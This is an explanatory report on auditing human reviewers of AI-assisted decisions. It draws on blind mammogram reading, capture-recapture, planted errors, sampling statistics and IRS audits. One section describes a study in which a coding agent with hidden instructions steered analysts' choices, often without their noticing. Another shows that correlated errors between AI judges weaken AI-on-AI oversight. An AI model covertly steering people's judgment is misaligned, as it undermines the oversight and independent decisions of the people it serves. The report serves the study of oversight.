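Suppose two blind readers each grant 70% of 200 applications. They both grant 125 and both refuse 45, so they agree on 170, or 85%. Two people who each granted 70% at random would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.64.

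If each reader granted 90% of applications instead, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17. A low kappa can therefore mean that the readers are poor, or just that refusals are rare, so a few disagreements lower it sharply. The office should report kappa next to the raw agreement. A high kappa doesn't show that the readers are right, since two people who misunderstand a rule in the same way can agree perfectly.

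A third person or a panel arbitrates disagreements, with the answers unlabelled as in ordinary re-review. The arbitrators also need some cases on which both readers agreed, mixed in at random. Otherwise the office will treat every agreed decision as correct, which is the assumption it set out to test.

### Two readers for every mammogram

In breast screening in England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The second reader can sometimes see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used this variation to look for copying in the screening of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For about a third of the women, the software showed the word "Entered" instead of the first reader's opinion.

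| How often the two readers disagreed | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 3.57% | 3.37% | 0.20 points |
| Women the first reader recalled | 38.61% | 33.01% | 5.60 points |

The overall gap looks negligible because the first reader recalls only about one woman in twenty. Among those women, second readers disagreed about 15% less often when they could see the first reader's decision.

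Second readers of mammograms were more likely to recall a woman for further tests when they could see that the first reader had recalled her, but seeing a decision not to recall made no difference. For women attending their first screening, Cooper and colleagues estimate that second readers agreed with a recall 69.8% of the time when they could not see the first reader's decision and 74.7% when they could. If the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader did so 2.3% of the time either way. Perhaps a decision not to recall has little influence because readers expect most mammograms to be normal anyway. A benefits office should likewise calculate deference separately for proposed grants and proposed refusals.

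English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group for arbitration, so a second reader who copies a doubtful recall also prevents that further check. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blind and 4.16% when not. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blind reading and 20.6% without it. Screening found cancer in about the same share of all women either way.

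Centres chose their own practice, so these differences may not all come from blinding. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was going to be blind, even though there was no second opinion yet to influence them. But the difference in recalls after arbitration was similar at six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are less likely to be the only explanation.

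Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of screening without arbitration, in which blind double reading detected 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for non-blind double reading. Blind reading also led to more biopsies that found nothing harmful.

Blind second opinions take a lot of work for each extra error they find. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes another Dutch series of 99,013 mammograms, in which the first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The blind second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. That is about 1,200 extra readings for each additional cancer. A screening programme may well think that worthwhile, but a benefits office could probably do it only for a sample.

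### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two independent readers also make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch and a blind second reader finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second reader found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reader finds half of all errors, the 10 found must be half of the total:

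estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The Canadian smear laboratory used similar reasoning when it corrected its miss rate with a quick first look. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 5 errors would give a total of 24, and an overlap of 7 would give 17.

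Arbitrators have to remove false alarms first, because only real errors count. The second reader has to be blind so that the two readers find errors independently. If the second reader copies some of the first reviewer's findings, the overlap grows and the estimated total shrinks.

Blinding doesn't correct for errors that both readers miss for the same reason. Suppose the batch contains another 20 errors that can be found only by noticing a nursery payment in a bank statement, and neither reader looks at bank statements. The estimated total is still 20 errors, but the true total is 40, so the first reviewer's true catch rate is 30% rather than the estimated 60%.

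Even without a complete blind spot, the estimate will be too low if some errors are harder for everybody to find. Suppose each reader has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy errors and a 20% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each reader finds 11 errors, and 8.5 of those are found by both. The formula then gives about 14 errors instead of 20.

The breast-screening figures show how much capture-recapture can underestimate the number of missed cancers. When the second reader was blind, screening found 3,355 cancers. The first reader had flagged 3,066 and the second 3,226, so if each cancer was flagged by at least one reader, both flagged 2,937. Capture-recapture then estimates a total of about 3,368, which would mean that the two readers missed only 13 cancers among 382,490 women. If English screening missed the same share of cancers as the Dutch programme with blind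 reading, the true number missed would be closer to 700.

Part of that difference arises because the count left out any cancer that only one reader flagged and the arbitrators dismissed, which makes the overlap look larger. But the main reason is probably that some tumours are nearly invisible to everyone. An office should treat a capture-recapture figure as a lower limit on its errors, unless its readers specialise in different parts of the file. Their findings will then overlap less than those of independent readers would, and the estimate can be too high.

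### Professionals who saw no recommendation

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to work without an AI, 474 to see grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to see grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants who had an AI which kind it was.

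Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the AI's advice in only 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. They would mostly have earned more by always following the AI, and the researchers describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice.

Comparison with professionals who worked alone shows that the AI changed who got the job, even though reviewers agreed with it only 55% of the time. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led people to favour Germans over Italians. An auditor who looked only at the agreement rate would have missed these effects and concluded that the reviewers were making up their own minds.

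The fair AI didn't remove the professionals' bias over nationality, and people's own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion, but its "applicants" were volunteers who had added up numbers or decided how much borrowed money to return. Hiring managers who have to work with the person they choose might give the AI's advice more or less thought.

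### Questions without a right answer

Some cases have no reference answer. Two good assessors may disagree about how much to award from a hardship fund, for example, without either being wrong. The office can still measure deference by randomising which of two defensible options the AI recommends. The recommendation is then unrelated to the merits of the case, so a difference in what people choose must come from the recommendation and the arguments the AI gives for it.

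Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, did this with 50 professional analysts. The analysts worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended whether to extend or end it. On the way they had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost
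- whether to compare farms' adjusted levels of output or their changes over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to count each farm equally or weight it by production

For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one. Participants didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

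On the four analytical choices, the reviewers sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored it. They chose an option about 14% of the time when the agent opposed it and 86% of the time when the agent favoured it, an effect of 72 percentage points.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, an office that tests deference only on the final decision may miss most of the AI's influence, because the AI has already determined what the reviewer is looking at.

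The participants often had no opinion. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the agent usually stated its side before the participant had taken one, and in 39% of decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched.

Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These figures are weaker evidence than the coin flips, because the reasons to prefer output per hectare are limited and a person who chose it independently might give the same ones. People asked to justify a method also tend to defend it, and may see no reason to say who suggested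 it. Still, an office that asks for written reasons should expect fluent, sensible ones from reviewers who took them from the AI.

Cornelißen describes several limits of the study. The agent had instructions to take a side and may argue less firmly without them. Participants did only one task, with invented data. They knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. None of this is likely to explain an effect of 72 points, but the effect could be considerably smaller for a benefits reviewer who has applied the same rules for ten years.

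The agent wasn't neutral without instructions either, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, they may therefore all reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

Working with the agent may have improved the analyses in other ways. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing whether the two groups had similar skills, but it suggests that an organisation could want its analysts to rely on the agent for code and still make the judgment calls themselves.

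### What an office should not randomise

Herdağdelen and colleagues could randomize the AI's recommendation because no farm depended on the answer. In a live benefits case, randomizing the recommendation could also change what the applicant receives. If the effect were anything like 72 points, chance would decide most of the cases. Even when both outcomes are defensible, the applicant is entitled to a decision based on somebody's judgment rather than chance. When one outcome is wrong, an office that showed the reviewer that recommendation would be deliberately misleading the person whose job is to prevent the error.

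Randomised recommendations should therefore be used only in closed or invented cases. In live cases, the office can safely randomise who gives a blind second opinion, as long as the normal review continues and arbitrators settle any disagreement before a letter goes out. The application then gets more scrutiny than usual. Replacing the usual review with a blind one is harder to justify if the AI is accurate. In the first hypothetical office, people without the AI's answer decided nearly 14% of cases wrongly, compared with 2% for people who had it.

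### Using a second AI as the blind reader

A second AI could read all 10,000 of the office's monthly cases for much less than it costs to have people read a sample. It can't measure deference, which depends on what a person would have decided without the AI. It might still find errors, as long as it doesn't make the same ones as the first AI.

Recent studies suggest that a second model will often share the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. The correlation was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and also between models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure related to kappa that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and found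 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The most capable model available may therefore also be the second reader most likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Adding more AI readers helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten models that judged other systems' outputs and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

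10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = about 3.5

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with specialised "decision models" and found that both kinds, including more powerful versions, made many of the same errors. The human raters who set the reference answers may have disagreed on some of these cases, so the true overlap could be smaller.

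A second AI can be useful even if it shares some of the first one's errors. Suppose each of the office's two AIs is wrong in 2% of cases, or 20 per 1,000. If their errors were independent, the second would repeat fewer than one of the first one's 20 errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.21, it would repeat four or five. It would still disagree with the first AI on about 15 of the 20, which is a higher catch rate than most human reviewers achieved in the planted-error experiments. With a correlation of 0.6, which is closer to what the office should fear from two versions of the same model, it would repeat about 12.

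The office can use a second AI from another developer to pick out cases for people to examine. It shouldn't treat agreement between the two AIs as proof that a decision was right or that the reviewer who approved it was careful. It also can't assume that a person will catch what both AIs miss, since Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that several judges share. The benefits office already has such a set in its library of checked cases. The office can run the second AI on the cases containing the first one's real errors and count how many of those errors the second AI repeats. It should also keep sending people a random sample of cases where the two AIs agree.

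## How many cases to check, and which ones

Planted errors, re-reviews and blind second opinions all rely on a sample, and results from a small sample can be mostly luck. How many cases the benefits office should check depends on whether it wants to judge the whole team or one person. Which cases it should pick depends on whether it wants to measure errors or correct as many as possible, a choice tax authorities have faced for decades.

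### How much a small sample can show

Suppose the office re-reviews 5% of its 10,000 monthly decisions, drawn at random. At a 2% base rate, those 500 decisions will contain about ten AI errors, or about one per reviewer. The number will vary from month to month, and 5 or 15 would not be unusual.

If reviewers caught five of the ten errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose ranges would include the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. With an interval this wide, the office could be missing four errors in five or doing as well as the careful reviewer.

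Seeded errors narrow the range much faster, because every seed is an error:

| Errors in the test | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Decisions to re-review to find that many real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% | 500 |
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% | 500 |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 20,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors. The office can get from 10 errors to 100 with seeds by preparing 90 more cases, but with re-review it would have to re-examine half the month's decisions to find that many.

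The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so a larger sample won't correct for seeds that are too easy or senior reviewers who overlook errors. The table also assumes that the seeds differ. A hundred answers to the same ten seeds give a less reliable estimate than answers to 100 different ones, because the result depends heavily on which ten the office chose.

### When a reviewer misses nothing

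A perfect score also has a margin of error. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended a formula known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

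A reviewer who misses none of 60 seeds probably has a miss rate below 5%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n seeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small samples, the office should solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 directly. With ten seeds, a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%.

The rule works for re-review too. If senior reviewers find no errors in 150 randomly drawn approvals, the share of all approvals that are wrong is probably below 2%. In an office that approved everything unread, 2% of approvals would be wrong, so ruling this out takes at least about 150 approvals with no errors found. The conclusion also depends on the senior reviewers being able to notice the errors.

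The upper limit from the rule of three is a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose one reviewer misses none of 40 seeds and another misses 3 of 60. An office that used the rule of three for the first and the plain miss rate for the second would record 7.5% and 5%, and rank the reviewer with the perfect score lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that combining several such limits in one calculation compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends replacing the deliberately cautious limit with whatever is already known about the risk, which for a reviewer includes how well their colleagues do.

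### Ranking people by luck

A manager with ten scores will be tempted to put them in order. Suppose all ten reviewers have a true catch rate of 80% and each gets ten seeds a month. Any one of them will score 6 or fewer about 12% of the time, so the chance that at least one does so in a given month is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ = about 72%

There is also a 68% chance that at least one reviewer catches all ten. The office would often seem to have one excellent reviewer and one poor one, even though all ten people are equally good. Over a year, each reviewer has a 79% chance of scoring 6 or below in at least one month.

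Weak reviewers can also get lucky. Someone who catches only half of all errors will catch at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time.

Re-review is even less suitable for judging individuals. Each reviewer handles only about 20 wrong AI decisions a month. Even if senior staff re-examined all 1,000 of one reviewer's decisions and found that the reviewer had caught 16 of the 20 errors, the interval for that reviewer's catch rate would run from 56% to 94%. Anthropic's experiment gave one dangerous command to each of 1,053 testers, which puts the group's catch rate between about 12% and 16%, but a single result is almost no evidence about any one tester.

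The simplest remedy is to pool results over time, as the airport researchers advise. After a year the office has 120 seeds per reviewer, and the interval for someone who caught 96 of them is 72% to 87%. But an annual figure is slow to show a change. A reviewer who catches 80% for nine months and 40% for the last three still averages 70%.

Shrinkage makes better use of a short record. The office moves each reviewer's score towards the team average, and moves it further when the score rests on fewer seeds:

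estimate = team average + reliability × (reviewer's score − team average)

Buser and colleagues found a reliability of 0.7 for airport screeners with about 100 projected threats each. By the standard formula for shorter tests, ten threats each would give about 0.19. If the benefits reviewers vary about as much as those screeners did and catch 80% on average, a reviewer who catches 6 of 10 has an estimated catch rate of 76%, while one who catches 60 of 100 has an estimated rate of 66%, which is much better evidence of a problem.

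The same formula gives an estimated miss rate of 8% for the reviewer who missed none of 60 seeds. That is above the 5% limit from the rule of three, because the rule doesn't take into account the 20% miss rate among colleagues.

Shrinkage can greatly overstate the catch rate of a reviewer who reads nothing. A reviewer who catches none of ten seeds would get an estimate of 65%, yet a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would miss all ten only about once in ten million times. The formula assumes that people vary moderately around an average, and a rubber-stamper in a careful team breaks that assumption. The office should look for extreme scores before it applies shrinkage.

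### Testing until the answer is clear

An office can also decide how many seeds to use as the results come in. One method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The office picks an acceptable catch rate, say 80%, and an unacceptable one, say 50%. It then keeps track of how much better the unacceptable rate explains the reviewer's results than the acceptable rate does.

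The figure starts at 1. Each catch multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each miss multiplies it by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If it reaches 19, as it would after four misses in a row from the start, the office concludes that the reviewer's catch rate is closer to 50%. If it falls to 1/19, as it would after seven catches in a row from the start, the office concludes that the rate is closer to 80%. With these limits, the chance of a wrong conclusion is about 5% for a reviewer whose true rate is 80% or 50%.

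Such a test takes about 15 seeds on average, compared with about 25 for a fixed-length test with similar error rates. At ten seeds a month, that is six or seven weeks instead of about eleven. The test will take longer for a reviewer whose true rate is around 65%, because the results fit both of the rates being compared about equally well.

Running an ordinary significance test every month and stopping when the result seems significant is a bad idea. In large samples, ten looks at a test with a 5% false-positive rate raise the chance of at least one false positive to about 19%. Wald's limits account for repeated looks.

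Once a reviewer passes the test, the office can restart it to detect a later decline. That means about eight tests per reviewer a year, or 80 across the team. At a 5% error rate, up to four of those tests could wrongly fail a good reviewer, so a failed test should lead to more seeds and a conversation before any harsher step.

### Random audits and audits of suspicious returns

In re-review, the office must also choose which decisions to examine. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run two kinds of audit because no single kind meets all its needs.

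The IRS's National Research Program examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. Its other audits, called operational audits, concentrate on returns that a scoring system rates as likely to understate the tax owed, and usually examine only particular issues.

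*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used stored NRP results to compare random audits with targeted ones. Random audits found $12.7 million in unpaid tax, and 53% of them found less than $200. The same number of audits, aimed at the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, found $43.6 million, and 37% of them found less than $200.

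Targeted audits find more errors per audit than random ones, but neither they nor re-checks of appealed decisions can show how common errors are overall. The IRS therefore leaves its operational audits, which are targeted, out of its estimate of how much individuals underreport.

Targeting also depends on the random audits, because the IRS uses their results to build its scoring system. Without these audits, the IRS would have to update the scores using only returns it had chosen using the old scores, and it could miss a new kind of evasion among low-scoring returns.

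Random audits in the benefits office mostly take staff time, because a senior reviewer can re-read a file without asking the applicant for anything. Critics object that random tax audits burden taxpayers who have done nothing wrong, but that objection is weaker here.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

The office can examine more of the risky cases and still get a fair estimate by using stratified sampling. It divides the decisions into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each sampled case by the number of decisions it represents.

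Suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 decisions concern self-employed applicants, and the AI gets 11% of these wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The office re-reviews 200 self-employed cases and 300 others. Each self-employed case then represents 5 decisions, and each of the others represents 30. On average, the results would look like this if reviewers are better at catching errors in the self-employed cases:

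| | Self-employed | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Re-reviewed | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| AI errors in the sample | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Errors that reviewers caught | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Weight | 5 | 30 | |
| Estimated AI errors | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Estimated catches | 100 | 60 | 160 |

The correct, weighted catch rate is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%. Without the weights, the office would calculate a catch rate of 22 ÷ 25, or 88%, and an AI error rate of 5% instead of 2%.

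The sample contains 25 AI errors, compared with about ten in a simple random sample of the same size. The estimate of the AI's total errors also becomes slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 55 instead of 61. But the catch rate hardly benefits. Each error among ordinary applicants counts for 30, so one more catch or miss there would move the estimated catch rate by 15 points. A common formula gives the number of equally weighted errors that would be as informative:

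(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 200² ÷ (22 × 5² + 3 × 30²) = about 12

The 25 errors therefore give about as much precision as 12 from a simple random sample, barely more than the ten that such a sample would find. The extra errors help the office learn what goes wrong in self-employed cases, but it still needs seeds to measure the catch rate precisely.

If the office spent all 500 re-reviews on self-employed applicants, it would find 55 AI errors and calculate a catch rate of 91%. It would check none of the ordinary cases, which contain 30 of the month's 40 missed errors, and weighting the results could not correct for this because those cases had no chance of selection.

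### Combining targeting with estimation

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much there was. They treated the NRP's audits of returns for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they already knew the correct answer for every return. Each year, a selection method could pick 600 returns from more than 10,000. The results arrived a year late, as they might at a real agency, and the method then estimated the average underpayment. The researchers repeated the exercise on 20 different subsets of the data.

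Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, goes through these steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions.
3. It draws groups at random, favouring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random within the chosen group.
4. After the audits, it weights each result by one divided by the return's chance of selection.

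The last step is the same correction as in the benefits example. A return with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 returns, and one with a 50% chance stands for two. Raising the minimum chance for low-risk groups makes the estimate steadier, but the audits find less tax.

The main results were:

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Audits finding nothing | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
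|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, aimed at tax found | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Bias is the average error across repeated runs, and the standard deviation is how much the estimate varied from run to run. Random selection is unbiased in principle, so its 1.5% bias is due to chance. The differences in tax found among the four targeted methods are also small enough to be due to chance.

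Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and its estimates had almost no bias but varied a great deal. Its typical error, counting both bias and variation, was about 25% to 31%, compared with 15% for random selection. The mixture with 10% random audits had the lowest typical error, about 10%, because it used a model to fill in the returns that nobody had audited.

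Henderson and colleagues still reject the model-based estimates for most public uses, because nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small. That seems right for an agency whose figures guide legislation. The benefits office has reason for caution too, because an update to the AI could change which cases go wrong and leave the model out of date. The office would have about ten real errors a month to train the model on, so sampling two or three broad groups at fixed rates is more realistic.

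A 2018 US government standard asked for estimates of improper payments to be unbiased and within 3 percentage points. An office with a 2% error rate could meet that margin with about 85 cases, but it would learn only that its error rate was between zero and 5%. For rare errors, the margin should be set relative to the error rate. Estimating a 2% rate to within half a percentage point, for example, would take about 3,000 cases.

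### Correcting for what the auditors miss

Even a random audit finds only the errors that the auditor notices. The IRS corrects for this with the method from Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), which separates the chance that a return contains a violation from the chance that the examiner detects it. Some examiners consistently find more violations than others on comparable returns, and the method uses those differences to estimate how much the others overlooked.

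GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains how the IRS corrects for underreporting that its examiners miss. The IRS estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, then raises every examiner's results to that level. This generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income. For 2014 to 2016, the correction raised estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The estimate for sole proprietors, who run one-person businesses, rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

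Nearly half of the estimate comes from a correction, so the correction's weaknesses matter. If every examiner, including the best, overlooks the same scheme, the estimate is too low. If the examiner who finds the most is sometimes wrong, the method can inflate everyone else's results to match. IRS officials told GAO that they didn't know whether the estimate was too high or too low overall, and couldn't easily check because the agency can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

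A small pilot gives some reason to suspect shared blind spots. Two groups of IRS examiners independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million. The specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the regular NRP examiners did.

The benefits office could try a simple version. Suppose three senior reviewers each re-read 2,000 randomly assigned decisions in a year, and each batch contains 8 wrong approvals. They find 7, 5 and 3, or 15 in total. If all three had done as well as the best, they would have found 21, which is closer to the true 24. But if two equally good reviewers found ten errors between them, the split would be 7 to 3 or more uneven about a third of the time, so the office could easily mistake luck for skill and adjust its figures upwards for no reason.

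It has better options than the IRS, because it can give the same file to two senior reviewers or test them with seeded errors.

### The state of random tax audits in the United States

According to GAO, the NRP's sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to around 13,000 a year for most of the years in between, then to 3,400 for 2016. The IRS attributed the reduction to declining resources. The sample for 2021 was 4,000 returns.

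For 2019, the IRS drew half of a sample of 8,000 returns in the traditional way and half with AI models that predict underreporting, and it has since dropped the traditional method. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups covering the whole population and chose another 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax. Only the 1,500 are a random sample in the traditional sense. The smaller sample also gives less detail. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 a year.

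The IRS adopted the new design before fully evaluating it. By August 2025, according to GAO's page on the recommendations, the agency had documented most of how the models work and drafted an evaluation plan, but it had paused a process for validating model updates because of competing priorities. It was also developing a new way to estimate what examiners miss, for a publication due in summer 2026.

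The published estimates are also out of date. The latest, from October 2024, puts the tax gap for 2022 at $696 billion. It still relies on audits of individual returns for 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted to reflect 2022 filing patterns (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). An update was due in autumn 2025. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to focus on the "addressable" part of the gap. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, quotes a New York Times report that the Trump administration had held up publication. On November 17, 2026, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported that the update was still unpublished, with no release date. The $606 billion in the headline is the $696 billion minus late payments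 and money collected through enforcement.

Targeted audits have also brought in less money. Revenue from IRS audits fell from about $10 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Without recent random audits, nobody can tell how much of that drop is tax that people still owe but the IRS no longer finds.

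### Splitting a fixed budget

The benefits office has no tax revenue to raise, so it can give more weight to measurement. Suppose its senior staff can prepare 100 seeds and do 500 re-reviews a month, for an audit rate of about 6%. A reasonable rule is to set aside enough of this capacity for measurement first and use the rest for suspicious cases.

Each of the ten reviewers gets the same number of seeds. The results give a usable catch rate for the whole office every month and for each reviewer after about a year. A sequential test is used to detect serious problems sooner.

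About 400 of the re-reviews go to a stratified random sample that covers every kind of decision. To estimate the AI's total errors as precisely as possible, the office should make each group's share roughly proportional to

number of decisions × √(AI error rate)

That is about 330 for the self-employed (1,000 × √0.11) and 900 for everyone else (9,000 × √0.01). The self-employed should therefore get about 27% of the sample, or 110 cases, and the others 290. In the first month the office won't know the error rates, so it can sample in proportion to each group's size and adjust later.

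The office uses the remaining 100 re-reviews where it expects problems, such as on cases under a new rule or the recent work of someone who failed a sequential test. It should correct any errors it finds, but leave these cases out of its estimates.

The four-to-one split is a judgment, and it depends on how well the office can target. In the stratified example, reviewers missed 10 errors in 1,000 self-employed cases and 30 in 9,000 others. A hundred re-reviews a month would find about one missed error a month among the self-employed, or one every three months among the others. At those rates, re-review corrects very few decisions for the work involved and is mainly useful for showing where the errors are. If the office learned to identify a group in which one approval in ten was wrong, the same 100 re-reviews would correct ten decisions a month, and the office should move more of the budget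 there.

If the budget shrinks, the office should try combining results from several months before it gives up random selection. The IRS did something similar in 2006, when it began basing its estimates on three years of audits so that it could take a smaller sample each year. An office that can afford only 200 random re-reviews a month could report each quarter on 600.

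## How reviewers behave when they know they may be tested

Reviewers who know that some of their cases are tests have a reason to check more carefully, but also to look for ways to pass without checking. Some will resent the tests. If an office plans its audits without considering these reactions, its reviewers may score well on the tests but still review cases poorly.

### When checking pays

The simplest model assumes a reviewer who cares only about their own time and income. For that person, checking a case is worthwhile if

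share of seeded cases × added chance of catching a seed by checking × cost of being found out ≥ effort of a check

In the benefits office, about 1% of cases are seeds. Suppose a reviewer who checks catches 80% of them and one who doesn't check catches none, so the added chance is 80%. A check takes four minutes, which the reviewer values at £1. The cost of being found out then has to be at least

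£1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80) = £125

The penalty could be an awkward conversation or a day of retraining rather than a fine, as long as the reviewer would pay £125 to avoid it. It applies to every missed seed. Someone who never checks misses eight more seeds a month than a careful colleague, so they incur the equivalent of £1,000 more in penalties, exactly what they save by skipping 1,000 checks.

Raising the share of seeds to 4% would reduce the required cost to about £31, but would also increase the prevalence effect described earlier. Re-review is a much weaker deterrent, because a skipped check usually goes unnoticed unless the AI made a mistake in that case. If senior reviewers re-examine 5% of decisions and the AI gets 2% wrong, the required cost is £1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.80), or £1,250.

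Most reviewers presumably care about the applicants too. A reviewer willing to put in £63 worth of effort to stop one wrong decision has reason to check every case even without tests, since 0.02 × 0.80 × £63 is about £1, the effort of checking one case. If the reviewer would put in only £50 worth, concern for applicants justifies 80p of that effort, and a penalty worth £25 per missed seed justifies the rest. But if the tests annoyed this reviewer enough to lower the £50 to £20, the penalty would have to rise to £85. An office that loses its reviewers' goodwill may therefore need harsher penalties to get the same amount of checking.

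### Evidence from call centres and tax offices

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested the self-interested model in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). A company that raised money by telephone paid its callers for the pledges they obtained, so they could earn more by recording doubtful answers as pledges. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. For the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported back to the callers, which changed how closely the callers thought the company was watching them.

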